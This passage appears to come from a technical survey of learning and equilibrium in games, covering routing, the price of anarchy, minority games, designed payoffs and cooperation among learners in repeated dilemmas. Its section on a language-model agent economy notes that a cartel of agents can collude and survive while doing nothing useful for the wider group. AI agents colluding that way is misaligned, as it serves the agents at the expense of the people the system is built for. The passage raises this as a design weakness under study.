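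This happens because roughly a share p/2 of all best responses lead straight to an equilibrium, however large the game is. Players make on the order of √n moves before they start repeating themselves, so in a large enough game they almost always find an equilibrium first. The share is about one in 20 when p is 0.1 but only one in 200 when p is 0.01, in which case each player would need tens of thousands of actions to choose from before they were likely to reach an equilibrium.

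### The order of play

In a potential game, players who adjust one at a time reach equilibrium in any order, provided everyone keeps getting turns. In other games with more than two players, the order can determine the outcome. One example is a game of the kind that Heinrich and colleagues use as an illustration. Players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails, and player 3 controls a switch. While the switch is off, player 1 wants to differ from player 2, and player 2 wants to match player 1. While it is on, player 1 prefers heads and player 2 prefers tails. Player 3 prefers it on only when player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails. In the only pure equilibrium, player 1 shows heads, player 2 shows tails and the switch is on.

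Suppose both coins show tails, the switch is off, and the players move in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 changes to heads and player 2 follows. Player 3 sees two heads and leaves the switch off. Player 1 then changes to tails, player 2 follows, and player 3 again leaves the switch off. After six turns the game is back where it started. The coins differ once in each round, after player 1 moves, but player 2 always matches them again before player 3's turn.

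If the next player to move is chosen at random, player 3 is as likely as player 2 to act first when play reaches heads and tails. Each round of the cycle then has an even chance of ending in equilibrium, and play starting from two tails takes 15 turns on average to reach it.

Heinrich and colleagues proved that when players adjust in a fixed order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players grows, or as the number of actions grows for at least two players. This probability depends mainly on q, the smallest number of combinations of the others' actions that any player can face, and falls roughly in proportion to 1/√q. In their simulations, games with the same q had similar success rates. For example, a game with ten players and two actions each has the same q as a game with two players and 512 actions each, which reaches a pure equilibrium about 8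 per cent of the time.

When at least three players moved in random order, simulated play almost always reached a pure equilibrium if the game had one, even in fairly small games. If the order is fixed, players who return to an earlier combination of actions at the same point in the order must repeat the moves that followed. A random order lets them leave a cycle wherever someone outside it wants to switch, and larger games usually offer more such exits. In three-player games, making more of the sequence random raised the success rate, but successful runs took longer.

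With only two players, a random order does not help, because a player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time. Two players can escape cycles by switching to a better action that need not be the best one. Mimun and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that, when the number of actions is large, such players almost always reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, while players who always choose the best response almost never do.

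### Paths to equilibrium in larger games

When Heinrich and colleagues published their simulations, random order had been proved to work only in games with many players and two actions each. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, extended the result by studying which combinations of actions players can reach. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and if best responses, taken in a suitable order, can lead from any combination of actions that isn't a pure equilibrium to every one that is. In a connected game, players who move in random order will eventually follow such a path, as will players who use best response with inertia.

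Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, provided the number of actions per player stays small by comparison. Games without best-response cycles become rare even faster. Most large games therefore contain both cycles and ways out of them. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility results still hold, but for pure equilibria, the exceptions they rely on make up a tiny fraction of large games.

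Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, studied games with a fixed number of players and a growing number of actions. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 100 per cent for two players, 1.3 per cent for three and 0.002 per cent for four.

Working backwards from an equilibrium shows why two players are different. A line is the set of all action combinations that differ only in one player's action. From anywhere on a line, that player's best response leads to the same point. With m players, an equilibrium is the best-response point of m lines. Each of these lines contains, on average, about m − 1 points that are also the best-response points of further lines, and the same is true of those lines in turn.

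With three players, each line leads back to two further lines on average. The process starting from each of the first three lines has about a 20 per cent chance of dying out, so all three die out with a probability of about 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The equilibrium is hard to reach only in that case. With two players, each line leads back to only one further line on average, and a random process of this kind always dies out. Most starting points in a large two-player game therefore have no path to a given equilibrium.

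These theorems don't establish how quickly players reach an equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues expect the time under best response with inertia to grow exponentially with the number of players, so an equilibrium that players are certain to reach may still have little practical relevance.

### Are real games like random ones?

In a randomly drawn game, the payoffs for each combination of actions are unrelated to those for similar combinations. Real payoffs are usually more orderly. If the four drivers on two roads from the section on potential games had random payoffs, their game would have three four-step best-response cycles on average. There are 24 ways to pick two drivers and fix what the other two do, and each produces a cycle with probability 1/8. The actual road game has no such cycles because it is a potential game.

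Pangallo and colleagues list road traffic among the complicated and competitive situations their results might cover, along with pricing, financial markets, auctions and elections. Traffic is a poor example, because ordinary congestion has a potential function. In their 2023 paper, Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that giving every possible set of preferences equal weight, as they do, makes potential games extremely rare, even though such games are a good model of congestion. They add that nobody knows in advance which weights would be better.

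Pangallo and colleagues compare their method with Robert May's work in ecology. May found that large, randomly generated ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they are probably not typical of random ones, and ecologists are still working out why. It is less clear what needs explaining in games, because nobody knows how often real strategic situations settle. Pangallo and colleagues leave two possibilities open. Real games may resemble random ones, in which case equilibrium describes complicated, competitive situations poorly. Or the games people design may be special, in which case the difference needs explaining.

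The results are most useful as a baseline for judging the assumption that learning leads to equilibrium. When two players have many options and conflicting interests, an economist who makes this assumption should be able to name the feature of the game that justifies it. The assumption needs less justification in larger groups, provided the game has a pure equilibrium, players do not move in a fixed order and there is enough time.

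Bichler and colleagues used learning programs to find equilibria in a wide variety of auctions for which no equilibrium formula is known, although no theorem guarantees that the programs will succeed. Johnston and colleagues, who discuss this work, think the high connectivity of random games may partly explain the programs' success. But auction rules also give payoffs a regular structure, and we can't tell from the programs' success which of the two is responsible.

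## What the group gets when nobody organises it

Whether a population settles does not determine how well it does. If everyone in the stag hunt hunts hare, the hunters have settled and their choices match perfectly, yet they would all earn more if they all hunted stag. The two players in Shapley's game never settle, but together they earn more than they would in equilibrium. The claims that agents settle, that their behaviour looks coordinated, and that the result serves the group therefore each need separate evidence. The standard for the last claim is the social optimum, the state with the highest total payoff, whether or not selfish agents would stay in it.

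### The quantity that drivers minimise

When a share x of drivers uses road A, the average trip on the two roads takes

x(10 + 20x) + (1 − x)(20 + 20(1 − x)) = 40x² − 50x + 40

minutes. This is lowest at x = 0.625, where the average is 24.375 minutes. Myopic drivers end up at x = 0.75 and average 25 minutes, because their switching lowers the potential function, 20x² − 30x + 30, instead. Someone who saw only the traffic counts might conclude that the drivers were pursuing a common goal. In a sense they are, but the goal is not the shortest average trip.

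The two quantities differ because a driver who joins a road slows everyone already on it, and the potential counts only the newcomer's own travel time. At the optimum, road A takes 22.5 minutes and road B takes 27.5, so a driver who moves from B to A saves five minutes. The other drivers on A lose 12.5 minutes in total and those still on B gain 7.5, a net loss of five minutes that cancels her gain. Each further driver who moves gains less than the others lose, but drivers keep moving until the two roads take equally long. Selfish route choice adds only about 38 seconds per trip in this network.

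### Pigou's example and the 4/3 bound

The loss is larger in an example by the economist Arthur Pigou. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone ends up on it and spends an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would spend an hour and half would spend 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes.

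The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the social optimum. In Pigou's example it is 4/3. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that it is at most 4/3 in a network of any size if the delay on each road is a fixed time plus a multiple of the road's traffic.

A short argument explains why. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium, y its traffic at the optimum, and c(f) = af + b its travel time. In equilibrium, every driver is on a fastest route at current travel times. If those times stayed frozen, moving the drivers to their optimal routes could not reduce the total, so

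Σ f c(f) ≤ Σ y c(f)

where the sums run over all roads. On each road,

y c(f) = y c(y) + ay(f − y)

The product y(f − y) is largest when y is half of f, so the last term is at most af²/4, which is at most a quarter of f c(f). Summing over the roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimal total. In Pigou's example, all of these inequalities are equalities.

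The argument assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. When single drivers make a noticeable difference, Sakos shows that the worst ratio for the same kind of delay is 5/2. Steeper delays also raise the ratio. It is 1.626 if Pigou's second road takes x² hours and 2.151 if the road takes x⁴ hours, and it grows without limit as the power rises. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras note in *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017) that fourth-power delays are a reasonable model of real roads.

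Under selfish routing, adding a road can even make every driver's trip longer. In a network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, drivers choose between two routes. Each route combines a road that always takes one hour with a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and the two routes have these roads in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. If a new link instantly connects the two x-hour roads, every driver takes it to avoid the one-hour roads. Each x-hour road then carries all the drivers and takes an hour, so the trip takes two hours. No driver can save time by going back to an old route.

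### Efficiency without equilibrium

The 4/3 bound can be extended to traffic that never settles into equilibrium, because its proof uses equilibrium only in the first inequality. Drivers with no regret satisfy that inequality on average over many days, since none of them would have saved time by always taking the route assigned to them at the optimum. The second step holds on each day separately. Average travel time is therefore at most 4/3 of the optimum plus 4/3 of the drivers' average regret.

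Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, made this reasoning general. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost when everyone's actions are s, C(s) the total cost, and y the optimal set of actions. A game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that

Σᵢ Cᵢ(yᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(y) + μC(s)

for every s. The left side adds up what each agent would pay by moving alone to its optimal action. If regret vanishes, average total cost is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. The argument above corresponds to λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. For routing with many small drivers, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved something stronger: if drivers have low regret, then on most days traffic is close to equilibrium as well.

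The guarantee no longer holds when regret is high. When all drivers on the two roads switch every day, they average 35 minutes, which is 1.44 times the optimum and above the equilibrium bound. Each driver would have averaged 20 minutes by staying on road A, so each has a regret of 15 minutes a day.

*The route to chaos in routing games* contains a more extreme case. Drivers use multiplicative weights to choose between two identical roads. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. Heavier traffic widens the differences in delay, which has the same effect as larger steps, so beyond a certain volume the drivers swing back and forth between the roads. As traffic grows without limit, average cost approaches its worst possible value from almost every starting point. Misiurewicz, Piliouras and their co-authors point out that drivers have large regret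 in this model because the rule uses actual delays instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1. A price of anarchy of 1 is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that drivers reach equilibrium or have low regret.

### Commuters in Singapore

Monnot and colleagues looked for these losses in real commutes. As part of a national science project, students in Singapore carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. After cleaning, the data covered 15,875 students, 57 per cent of whom used public transport. The researchers analysed the students' morning trips to school.

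More than 60 per cent of students with several recorded trips always used the same main means of transport, and about 94 per cent of those who did also took the same route each time. This is what an equilibrium would look like, but people may also repeat a slow route out of habit.

Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest one who lived nearby, left within the same 20 minutes, and went to the same school by the same kind of transport. Among the other students, the average gap was six minutes and the median was four minutes and 40 seconds, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. For 5 per cent of students, the gap was more than 22 minutes. The comparison misses faster routes that no classmate used, and it counts some differences in walking distance as differences in route choice. Monnot and colleagues add that students may have preferred a cheaper or cooler route, or one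 they could share with friends.

Calculating the social optimum for a whole city would require knowing everyone's trips and the delay formula for every road. Monnot and colleagues instead divided recorded travel times by estimates for light traffic from Google's Directions service. Since no planner can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, this ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. It was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. They called it the Stress of Catastrophe, then renamed it the Free-flow Index in the journal version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022).

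Most of the ratio's excess over 1 may not come from selfish choices. In the two-road example, a lone driver would take road A and arrive in 10 minutes. The same method therefore gives a ratio of 2.5, although selfish choices add less than 3 per cent to the average trip. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, an earlier 2017 paper by the same three researchers from the same project, estimated the price of anarchy itself at between 1.11 and 1.22.

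Singapore's commuters appear to lose far less than the worst case of 2.151 for fourth-power delays. The figures do not measure what happens when nobody organises traffic, because Singapore charges drivers for using busy roads and limits the number of cars. The sample also contained few trips to the city centre, where many adults work. The public transport baseline leaves out waiting time, so part of the 1.18 is waiting.

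A low price of anarchy can also coexist with terrible traffic, as Monnot and colleagues stress. Suppose ten times as many drivers use Pigou's network. In equilibrium a tenth of them fill the variable road until it takes an hour, and the rest take the fixed road. Everyone still spends an hour, but a planner could now cut total travel time by only 2.5 per cent, because there are too many cars for better routing to help much.

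### Who gets the benefit

Outcomes can be efficient on average and still differ greatly between groups. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated commuters who adapt at different speeds. Each commuter estimates the cost of every route and usually takes the one with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries a route at random, less often as time goes on. After each trip, the commuter moves that route's estimate part of the way towards the cost just experienced, and faster learners move it further. There were 100 commuters at each of two starting points, and one group learned up to five times as fast as the other. The researchers repeated each 10,000-round simulation 40 times.

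In a version of Braess's network with two starting points, groups that learned at the same speed had about the same travel times. When the speeds differed, the faster learners had shorter travel times, and the gap remained at the end of training. It widened after the new link opened. The total travel time was similar in both cases, so a planner who tracked only the total would have missed the gap between the groups.

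The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to Central station from the west and the east of the city. Michailidis and colleagues compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the network with that line, and a possible future network with another link. In all three, the equilibrium is also the social optimum, and each extension lowers both total cost and the gap between west and east:

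| Network | Total cost in equilibrium | Gap in average cost between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With a further West–Amstel link | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Learning commuters did not always get these benefits. With the North–South line, total cost eventually reached the optimum at every combination of learning speeds, though it could take thousands of rounds. But when commuters from the east learned faster, those from the west ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium. With the further link, total cost stayed permanently above the optimum at some combinations of learning speeds.

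Michailidis and colleagues use learning speed to stand for money, time and access to information. They base this on research showing that poorer people explore their cities less and that richer people tolerate more risk. They did not measure how fast Amsterdam's commuters learn, so the simulations show that unequal adaptation can cause lasting inequality, but not how much of it exists.

### El Farol and the minority game

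Drivers in these models know how long their own trips take, and the group loses because they ignore other people's delays. In the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, the loss has a different cause. Each week, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If they all expected an empty bar, they would all go and be wrong. No single forecast can be right for everyone, so people try different rules of thumb and keep the ones that have worked.

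The minority game is a simpler version. An odd number of agents each choose −1 or +1, and those on the less popular side win. If A is the sum of all choices, an agent who chooses a scores −aA. Suppose 60 of 101 agents choose +1 and 41 choose −1, so A is 19. Each agent in the majority loses 19 and each in the minority gains 19, so the group loses 361 in total. The total loss is always A². It is smallest, at 1, when the agents split 51 to 50. If each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, it averages 101.

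In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina solved a version in which each agent has a few fixed strategies. Each strategy is a randomly filled table that gives an action for each of P possible pieces of information, such as the pattern of recent winners. Agents score their strategies on past results and use the logit formula to favour those with high scores. When they score a strategy they did not use, they assume that A would have been the same if they had used it. Economists use the term "price takers" for people who reason this way about prices.

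The assumption is slightly wrong, because each agent's own choice is part of A. At a split of 51 to 50, an agent in the majority loses 1 and concludes that it would have gained 1 on the other side. But if it had switched, the other side would have become the majority, and the agent would still have lost 1. The split is a Nash equilibrium and the best possible result for the group, yet all 51 agents in the majority think they would have done better by switching. A price taker overestimates the payoff of an unused strategy by 2 whenever that strategy would have chosen the other side.

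Even in a large crowd, an error of 2 is big enough to decide an agent's choice when the two sides are nearly equal, and it always favours strategies the agent is not using. In the exact solution for very large groups, this error changes how the whole group behaves.

With two strategies each, price takers do better as their number grows until P/N falls to about 0.337, which is about 380 agents for 128 pieces of information. By then they have removed every pattern in A that an outsider could exploit. After that, the loss per agent rises as more agents join. It rises especially fast if agents respond strongly to scores, because they tend to do the opposite of what they did the last time the same information came up.

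Marsili and colleagues found a Lyapunov function that explains this result. As price takers learn, they reduce H, a measure of how predictable A is. The group's loss per agent is approximately

H/N + 1 − G

where G is 1 if every agent sticks to one strategy and smaller if agents mix. Price takers can bring H down to zero, but they keep mixing because the strategy they are not using always looks better than it is. An observer who tested only for predictable patterns would call this market efficient, although its participants are losing more than they need to.

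Agents who correctly work out what each strategy would have earned reduce the group's total loss. Each settles on one strategy, and the group reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the loss per agent keeps falling as the group grows. The agents do not need full information for this. Marsili and colleagues gave the strategy in use a bonus η, which at η = 1 corrects the error in the agents' estimates on average. Below the critical value of P/N, even a tiny positive bonus reduces the loss substantially, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. An individual agent also earns more with a larger bonus, up to η = 1, if the others' behaviour stays the same.

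This weakens the large-population defence of myopia from the first section. An agent in a large group may have almost no influence on what others do later, but if all the agents ignore their own effects on the present result, they can still do worse. Correcting this mistake requires no foresight, since agents who add the bonus still don't predict how anyone will respond. Marsili and colleagues present the game as a toy model and accept that its assumptions about behaviour may not suit financial markets.

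### Tolls and designed payoffs

When an agent in the minority game switches sides, the group's total payoff changes by exactly twice as much as the agent's own. A switch that helps the agent therefore also helps the group, so the group would benefit if agents judged their payoffs correctly. Drivers already judge theirs correctly, but they need a reason to take other people's delays into account, which a toll can provide.

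Suppose each driver on the two roads pays a toll equal to the delay she causes others, which is worth 20x minutes on A and 20(1 − x) minutes on B. Including the toll, a trip costs 10 + 40x on A and 20 + 40(1 − x) on B. These costs are equal at x = 0.625, the social optimum. The potential function of the new game is the average travel time, 40x² − 50x + 40. Drivers who respond only to current costs now reduce average travel time when they switch, and the earlier convergence results for potential games still apply.

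A fixed toll worth five minutes on road A alone produces the same split, but it leaves every driver worse off until someone returns the money. Drivers on A spend 22.5 minutes and pay the equivalent of another five, and drivers on B spend 27.5 minutes, compared with 25 for everyone without the toll. Sharing the revenue equally gives each driver back the equivalent of 3.125 minutes, which reduces the total to 24.375. The toll works without anyone telling drivers where to go, but someone has to know the delay formulas, set the toll and return the money. The calculation also assumes that every driver puts the same value on a minute.

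Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that a designer of programs can fully determine their payoffs, while lawmakers can only add incentives to the preferences people already have. They call the group's goal the world utility and each learner's own payoff its private utility. Economists usually ask what a given set of incentives will lead to. Wolpert and Tumer instead ask how to choose private utilities that lead selfish learners to a high world utility, without modelling the whole system in detail.

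A good private utility must meet two requirements. Agents who raise it must also raise the world utility, and each agent must realistically be able to learn how to raise it. Using the group's total as every agent's private utility meets the first requirement but often fails the second, because an agent in a group of thousands can hardly detect its own effect. Each agent's private utility can instead be the difference between the group's total with and without that agent. On the two roads, this difference is the driver's own travel time plus the delay she causes others, so it gives the same incentives as the toll.

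Wolpert and Tumer report early successes with designed payoffs in routing data packets and in variants of El Farol. They also caution that letting agents trade with money will not serve every goal, because if it raises one world utility, it must lower the negative of that utility.

Later research, such as *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), optimises the price of anarchy by choosing agents' payoffs so that the group's guaranteed result is as good as possible. The paper also identifies a limit of Roughgarden's smoothness method, which in this setting requires agents' payoffs to add up to no more than the group's welfare, a condition that designed payoffs do not have to meet.

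### An economy of language-model agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions and payments to coordinate a group of agents. The agents all run on the same language model, whose parameters stay fixed, and differ only in their written instructions. Each agent has a condition that determines when it can act, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and some wealth. At each step, the highest bidder among the eligible agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Any reward for the result goes to the agent that has just acted.

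Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a verifier 4, and solving the problem brings a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4, so it gains 1. The verifier pays 4 and receives 10, so it gains 6. If the group fails, the verifier loses 4 while the other two still gain 1 each. Repeated failure eventually bankrupts the verifier. The executor then loses money too if no other agent is willing to continue from its work.

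Agents also pay a regular rent. The system removes bankrupt agents, replaces some of them with corrected versions, and makes slightly altered copies of rich ones. It sets a newcomer's bid just above its competitors' bids so that the newcomer gets at least one chance to act. No agent forecasts what others will do or changes its own bid. The population adapts only because some agents survive and others do not, much as in the biological reading of the replicator equation.

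The results are mixed. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues report that agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in their best run. Their average across runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent that could work on the whole problem. On financial research questions, the economy averaged 52.5 per cent and a single agent 45.0. The economy's average fell to 48.0 without the auction, to 33.5 when successful agents were not copied, and to 26.0 when failed agents were not replaced with corrected ones. On this task, the turnover of agents therefore contributed more than the auction.

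No central program decides which agent acts next, but the designers organised a great deal. They chose the starting roles, the tools each agent could use, the rewards, the rent, the rule for new bids and the limits on population size. Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average on MATH from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0. The economy reached about 57 per cent when it trained on easy problems first and about 47 per cent when it trained on hard ones first.

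Qi and colleagues also prove that the highest surviving bid for a recurring situation approaches the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that payoffs do not change over time and that good new agents keep getting chances to enter. The first assumption is hard to meet, because an agent's payoff includes the next winner's bid, which can change whenever agents enter or leave. Bankruptcy does not reliably remove agents that collude. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders, even if it does nothing useful for the wider group.

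## Cooperation among selfish learners in a repeated dilemma

A toll makes drivers account for the delays they cause others by raising the cost of a trip. When the same agents meet many times, their reactions to one another can have a similar effect without a toll. Researchers usually study this in the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a larger benefit b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, two cooperators earn 0.5 each and two defectors earn nothing. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 1 and leaves the cooperator with −0.5. Defecting earns an agent 0.5 more whatever its partner does, so in a single round the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

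In the repeated game, the two agents play many rounds and can base each choice on earlier ones. The game then has more than one Nash equilibrium, as the stag hunt does. If the game is long enough, the equilibria range from constant defection to full cooperation.

### Strategies that react, learners that do not look ahead

A reactive strategy is a pair of probabilities (p, q). The agent cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the partner defected. The second number measures forgiveness. The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity, or how much the agent's cooperation depends on the partner's last move. Every reactive strategy is a point in a square, and some of the points have names:

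| Strategy | p | q | Reciprocity r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 − c/b (here 0.5) | c/b (here 0.5) |

Two agents that play tit-for-tat do badly if they sometimes make mistakes. One accidental defection starts a series of retaliations that only another mistake can end. If each agent does the opposite of what it intends once in a thousand rounds, they cooperate only half the time in the long run. With the same error rate, two agents that play a generous version of tit-for-tat, forgiving half of all defections, cooperate in 99.8 per cent of rounds.

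An agent can retaliate and still be myopic, because reacting and learning are separate processes. During a game, its strategy (p, q) stays fixed and determines how it responds to its partner's last move. Between games, it adjusts p and q. To judge whether a change would raise its payoff, it considers how its partners' current strategies would respond to its moves. It is myopic because it does not forecast how those partners will adjust their own p and q.

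### The threshold c/b

Wolfe and Plotkin derive a simple condition for when such a learner gains by cooperating more. Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and q₂ + r₂ after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Agent 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round. Substituting for x₂ gives

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Agent 1 controls only x₁, which rises if it raises either of its own probabilities. It therefore gains from cooperating more if and only if br₂ > c, which means its partner's reciprocity, r₂, must exceed c/b.

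With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. A partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 has a reciprocity of 0.7, so each extra act of cooperation loses the learner 0.5 and returns 0.7 on average. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, it returns only 0.3. A partner that always cooperates has a reciprocity of zero, so a selfish learner does best by exploiting it.

Generous tit-for-tat lies exactly on the threshold, so its partner earns 0.5 per round no matter how the partner plays. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that 1 − c/b is the highest probability with which an agent with p = 1 can forgive a defection without letting its partner earn more by defecting.

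### Equal and unequal learning rates

In Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation, 2,500 agents start with strategies drawn evenly from the square, apart from a margin of 0.001 at the edges that represents occasional mistakes. At each step, every agent plays a long game against every other agent, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. All agents then simultaneously adjust p and q by gradient ascent on their own average payoff, with a step size set by their learning rate.

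When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, where each agent earns 0.499 per round, almost as much as if everyone always cooperated.

Both populations start by becoming less cooperative. Only about one agent in eight begins with a reciprocity above 0.5, and the payoff gradient points towards lower p and lower q everywhere in the square. Even at tit-for-tat, where this pull is weakest, an agent lowers its p in the first step by about 0.03 if its learning rate is 0.2 and by 0.0016 if its learning rate is 0.01.

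Fast learners soon defect almost all the time, so slow learners mostly face defectors. An agent uses p only after its partner has cooperated, which defectors hardly ever do. As a result, p has almost no effect on the agent's payoff, while q matters in nearly every round. Against a population of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p and have barely changed now lose their forgiveness (q) but keep their high p, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat. If everyone learns at the same rate, p falls early for all agents, and none keeps such a high p.

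In both populations, every agent's forgiveness eventually reaches its minimum. At that point the population with equal rates has a higher average p, but the one with unequal rates has more agents with very high p. To test which difference mattered, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates at this stage. Agents from the unequal population still reached generous tit-for-tat when they all received the same low rate, and agents from the equal population still ended in defection when they received unequal rates. Unequal rates therefore had their effect before the swap, by preserving reciprocity.

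A minority of reciprocal agents can turn the population around because they influence one another much more than they influence defectors. When nobody forgives, a partner's effect on agent 1's p is proportional to

(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

One partner with a reciprocity of 0.9 outweighs 42 partners that always defect if the agent itself has a reciprocity of 0.9, but only 1.5 if the agent always defects. The most reciprocal agents are therefore the first to become more cooperative. In the simulation, they were moving from tit-for-tat towards forgiveness by step 4,600, before any of the defectors had begun to shift towards cooperation. As reciprocity spread, the defectors also gained by cooperating. By step 5,800, every agent had the maximum p, and forgiveness averaged 0.41.

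The population's final approach to generous tit-for-tat was much slower. As average forgiveness neared 0.5, several agents began to exploit the others by lowering their p. The rest responded by forgiving less, and all but one of the exploiters raised their p again. The remaining exploiter still had a p of about 0.68 after 25,000 steps. Wolfe and Plotkin then followed a smaller, weighted sample of the population for ten billion further steps, with learning rates a hundred times higher, and that exploiter also came close to generous tit-for-tat.

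### Proofs and simulations

No theorem shows that unequal learning rates lead to generous tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin proved results about particular stages and relied on simulations for the rest.

They found a condition on the distribution of p that guarantees universal defection once nobody forgives. The population with equal rates did not meet it when it entered this stage, but did by step 1,900, so its later collapse follows from the theorem. A similar condition guarantees that agents reach tit-for-tat, but only if their forgiveness is held at its minimum. In the full model, agents start to forgive before they reach tit-for-tat, and the population with unequal rates had started to forgive before it met the condition. Another theorem shows that when every agent has the maximum p, generous tit-for-tat is the only state in which nobody gains by changing q.

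Generous tit-for-tat is not stable in the usual sense, since disturbing even one agent can lead agents away from it. Suppose all agents become slightly too forgiving, so that everyone's reciprocity drops below c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that the agents never return to generous tit-for-tat if they share one strategy and one learning rate and their steps are not too large. Each agent's partners have reciprocity below c/b, so each agent lowers both p and q. The proof does not apply to agents with different learning rates, because their strategies diverge at the first step.

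In simulations with 250 agents, Wolfe and Plotkin shifted a random fraction of the population by small random amounts, and repeated this 500 times each for populations with unequal and equal learning rates. Every agent returned to the maximum p when the rates were unequal, but none did when they were equal. Cooperation among unequal learners therefore lasts because they can recover it after temporary losses.

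The outcome also depends on the payoffs and the population size. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the ratio b/c, the spread of learning rates and the number of agents, with 25 simulated populations for each combination. Higher benefits made cooperation more common. At some low ratios, no spread of learning rates led to cooperation, while at some intermediate ratios only populations with a wide spread cooperated. With 1,000 agents, a sharp boundary separated the combinations that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. With 10 agents, the same combination often led to cooperation in some populations and defection in others, because chance determines whether a small population includes slow learners with high reciprocity.

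Small random changes to every update can also lead to cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added them, a population with equal learning rates settled near generous tit-for-tat. The same kind of noise did not help isolated pairs, of which 98.9 per cent fell below 5 per cent cooperation. Only about one pair in 64 starts with both agents above the threshold, but a large population is almost certain to include some highly reciprocal agents, and everyone meets them.

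### Random encounters instead of fixed pairs

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) had already compared pairs with populations in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*. Their agents all have the same small learning rate and use memory-one strategies, which can depend on both players' last moves. Each encounter is a repeated game of 10,000 rounds on average, after which both agents adjust their strategies to do better against that partner. In one version, 1,000 agents form 500 permanent pairs. In the other, every agent gets a new random partner after each adjustment.

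Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 3 per round, and mutual defection gave 1. Fixed pairs ended with an average payoff only slightly above 1. When equally selfish and myopic agents met random partners, the average first fell, then rose to 3 after about 100,000 adjustments per agent. Random partners also led to cooperation when agents tried small random changes and kept those that raised their payoff, although some populations fell short of the maximum. The number of adjustments needed per agent did not keep growing with population size.

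Fixed pairs of selfish learners also usually fail to cooperate when they learn by trying random changes instead of by gradient ascent. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated 100,000 such pairs with b = 2 and c = 1, and about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation. Most pairs cooperated when one learner was not purely selfish but tried to raise the pair's total payoff if both were earning similar amounts, and to reduce the gap if they were not. This gave its selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

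In a simplified version with reactive strategies, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin observed much the same sequence as Wolfe and Plotkin later did. Most agents moved towards defection, but some stayed near tit-for-tat and made cooperation worthwhile for the others. Forgiveness then rose to a moderate level. In both models, cooperation depends on some agents remaining reciprocal through the early decline and on diversity at the start. If everyone always defects from the beginning, neither random encounters nor unequal learning rates can produce cooperation.

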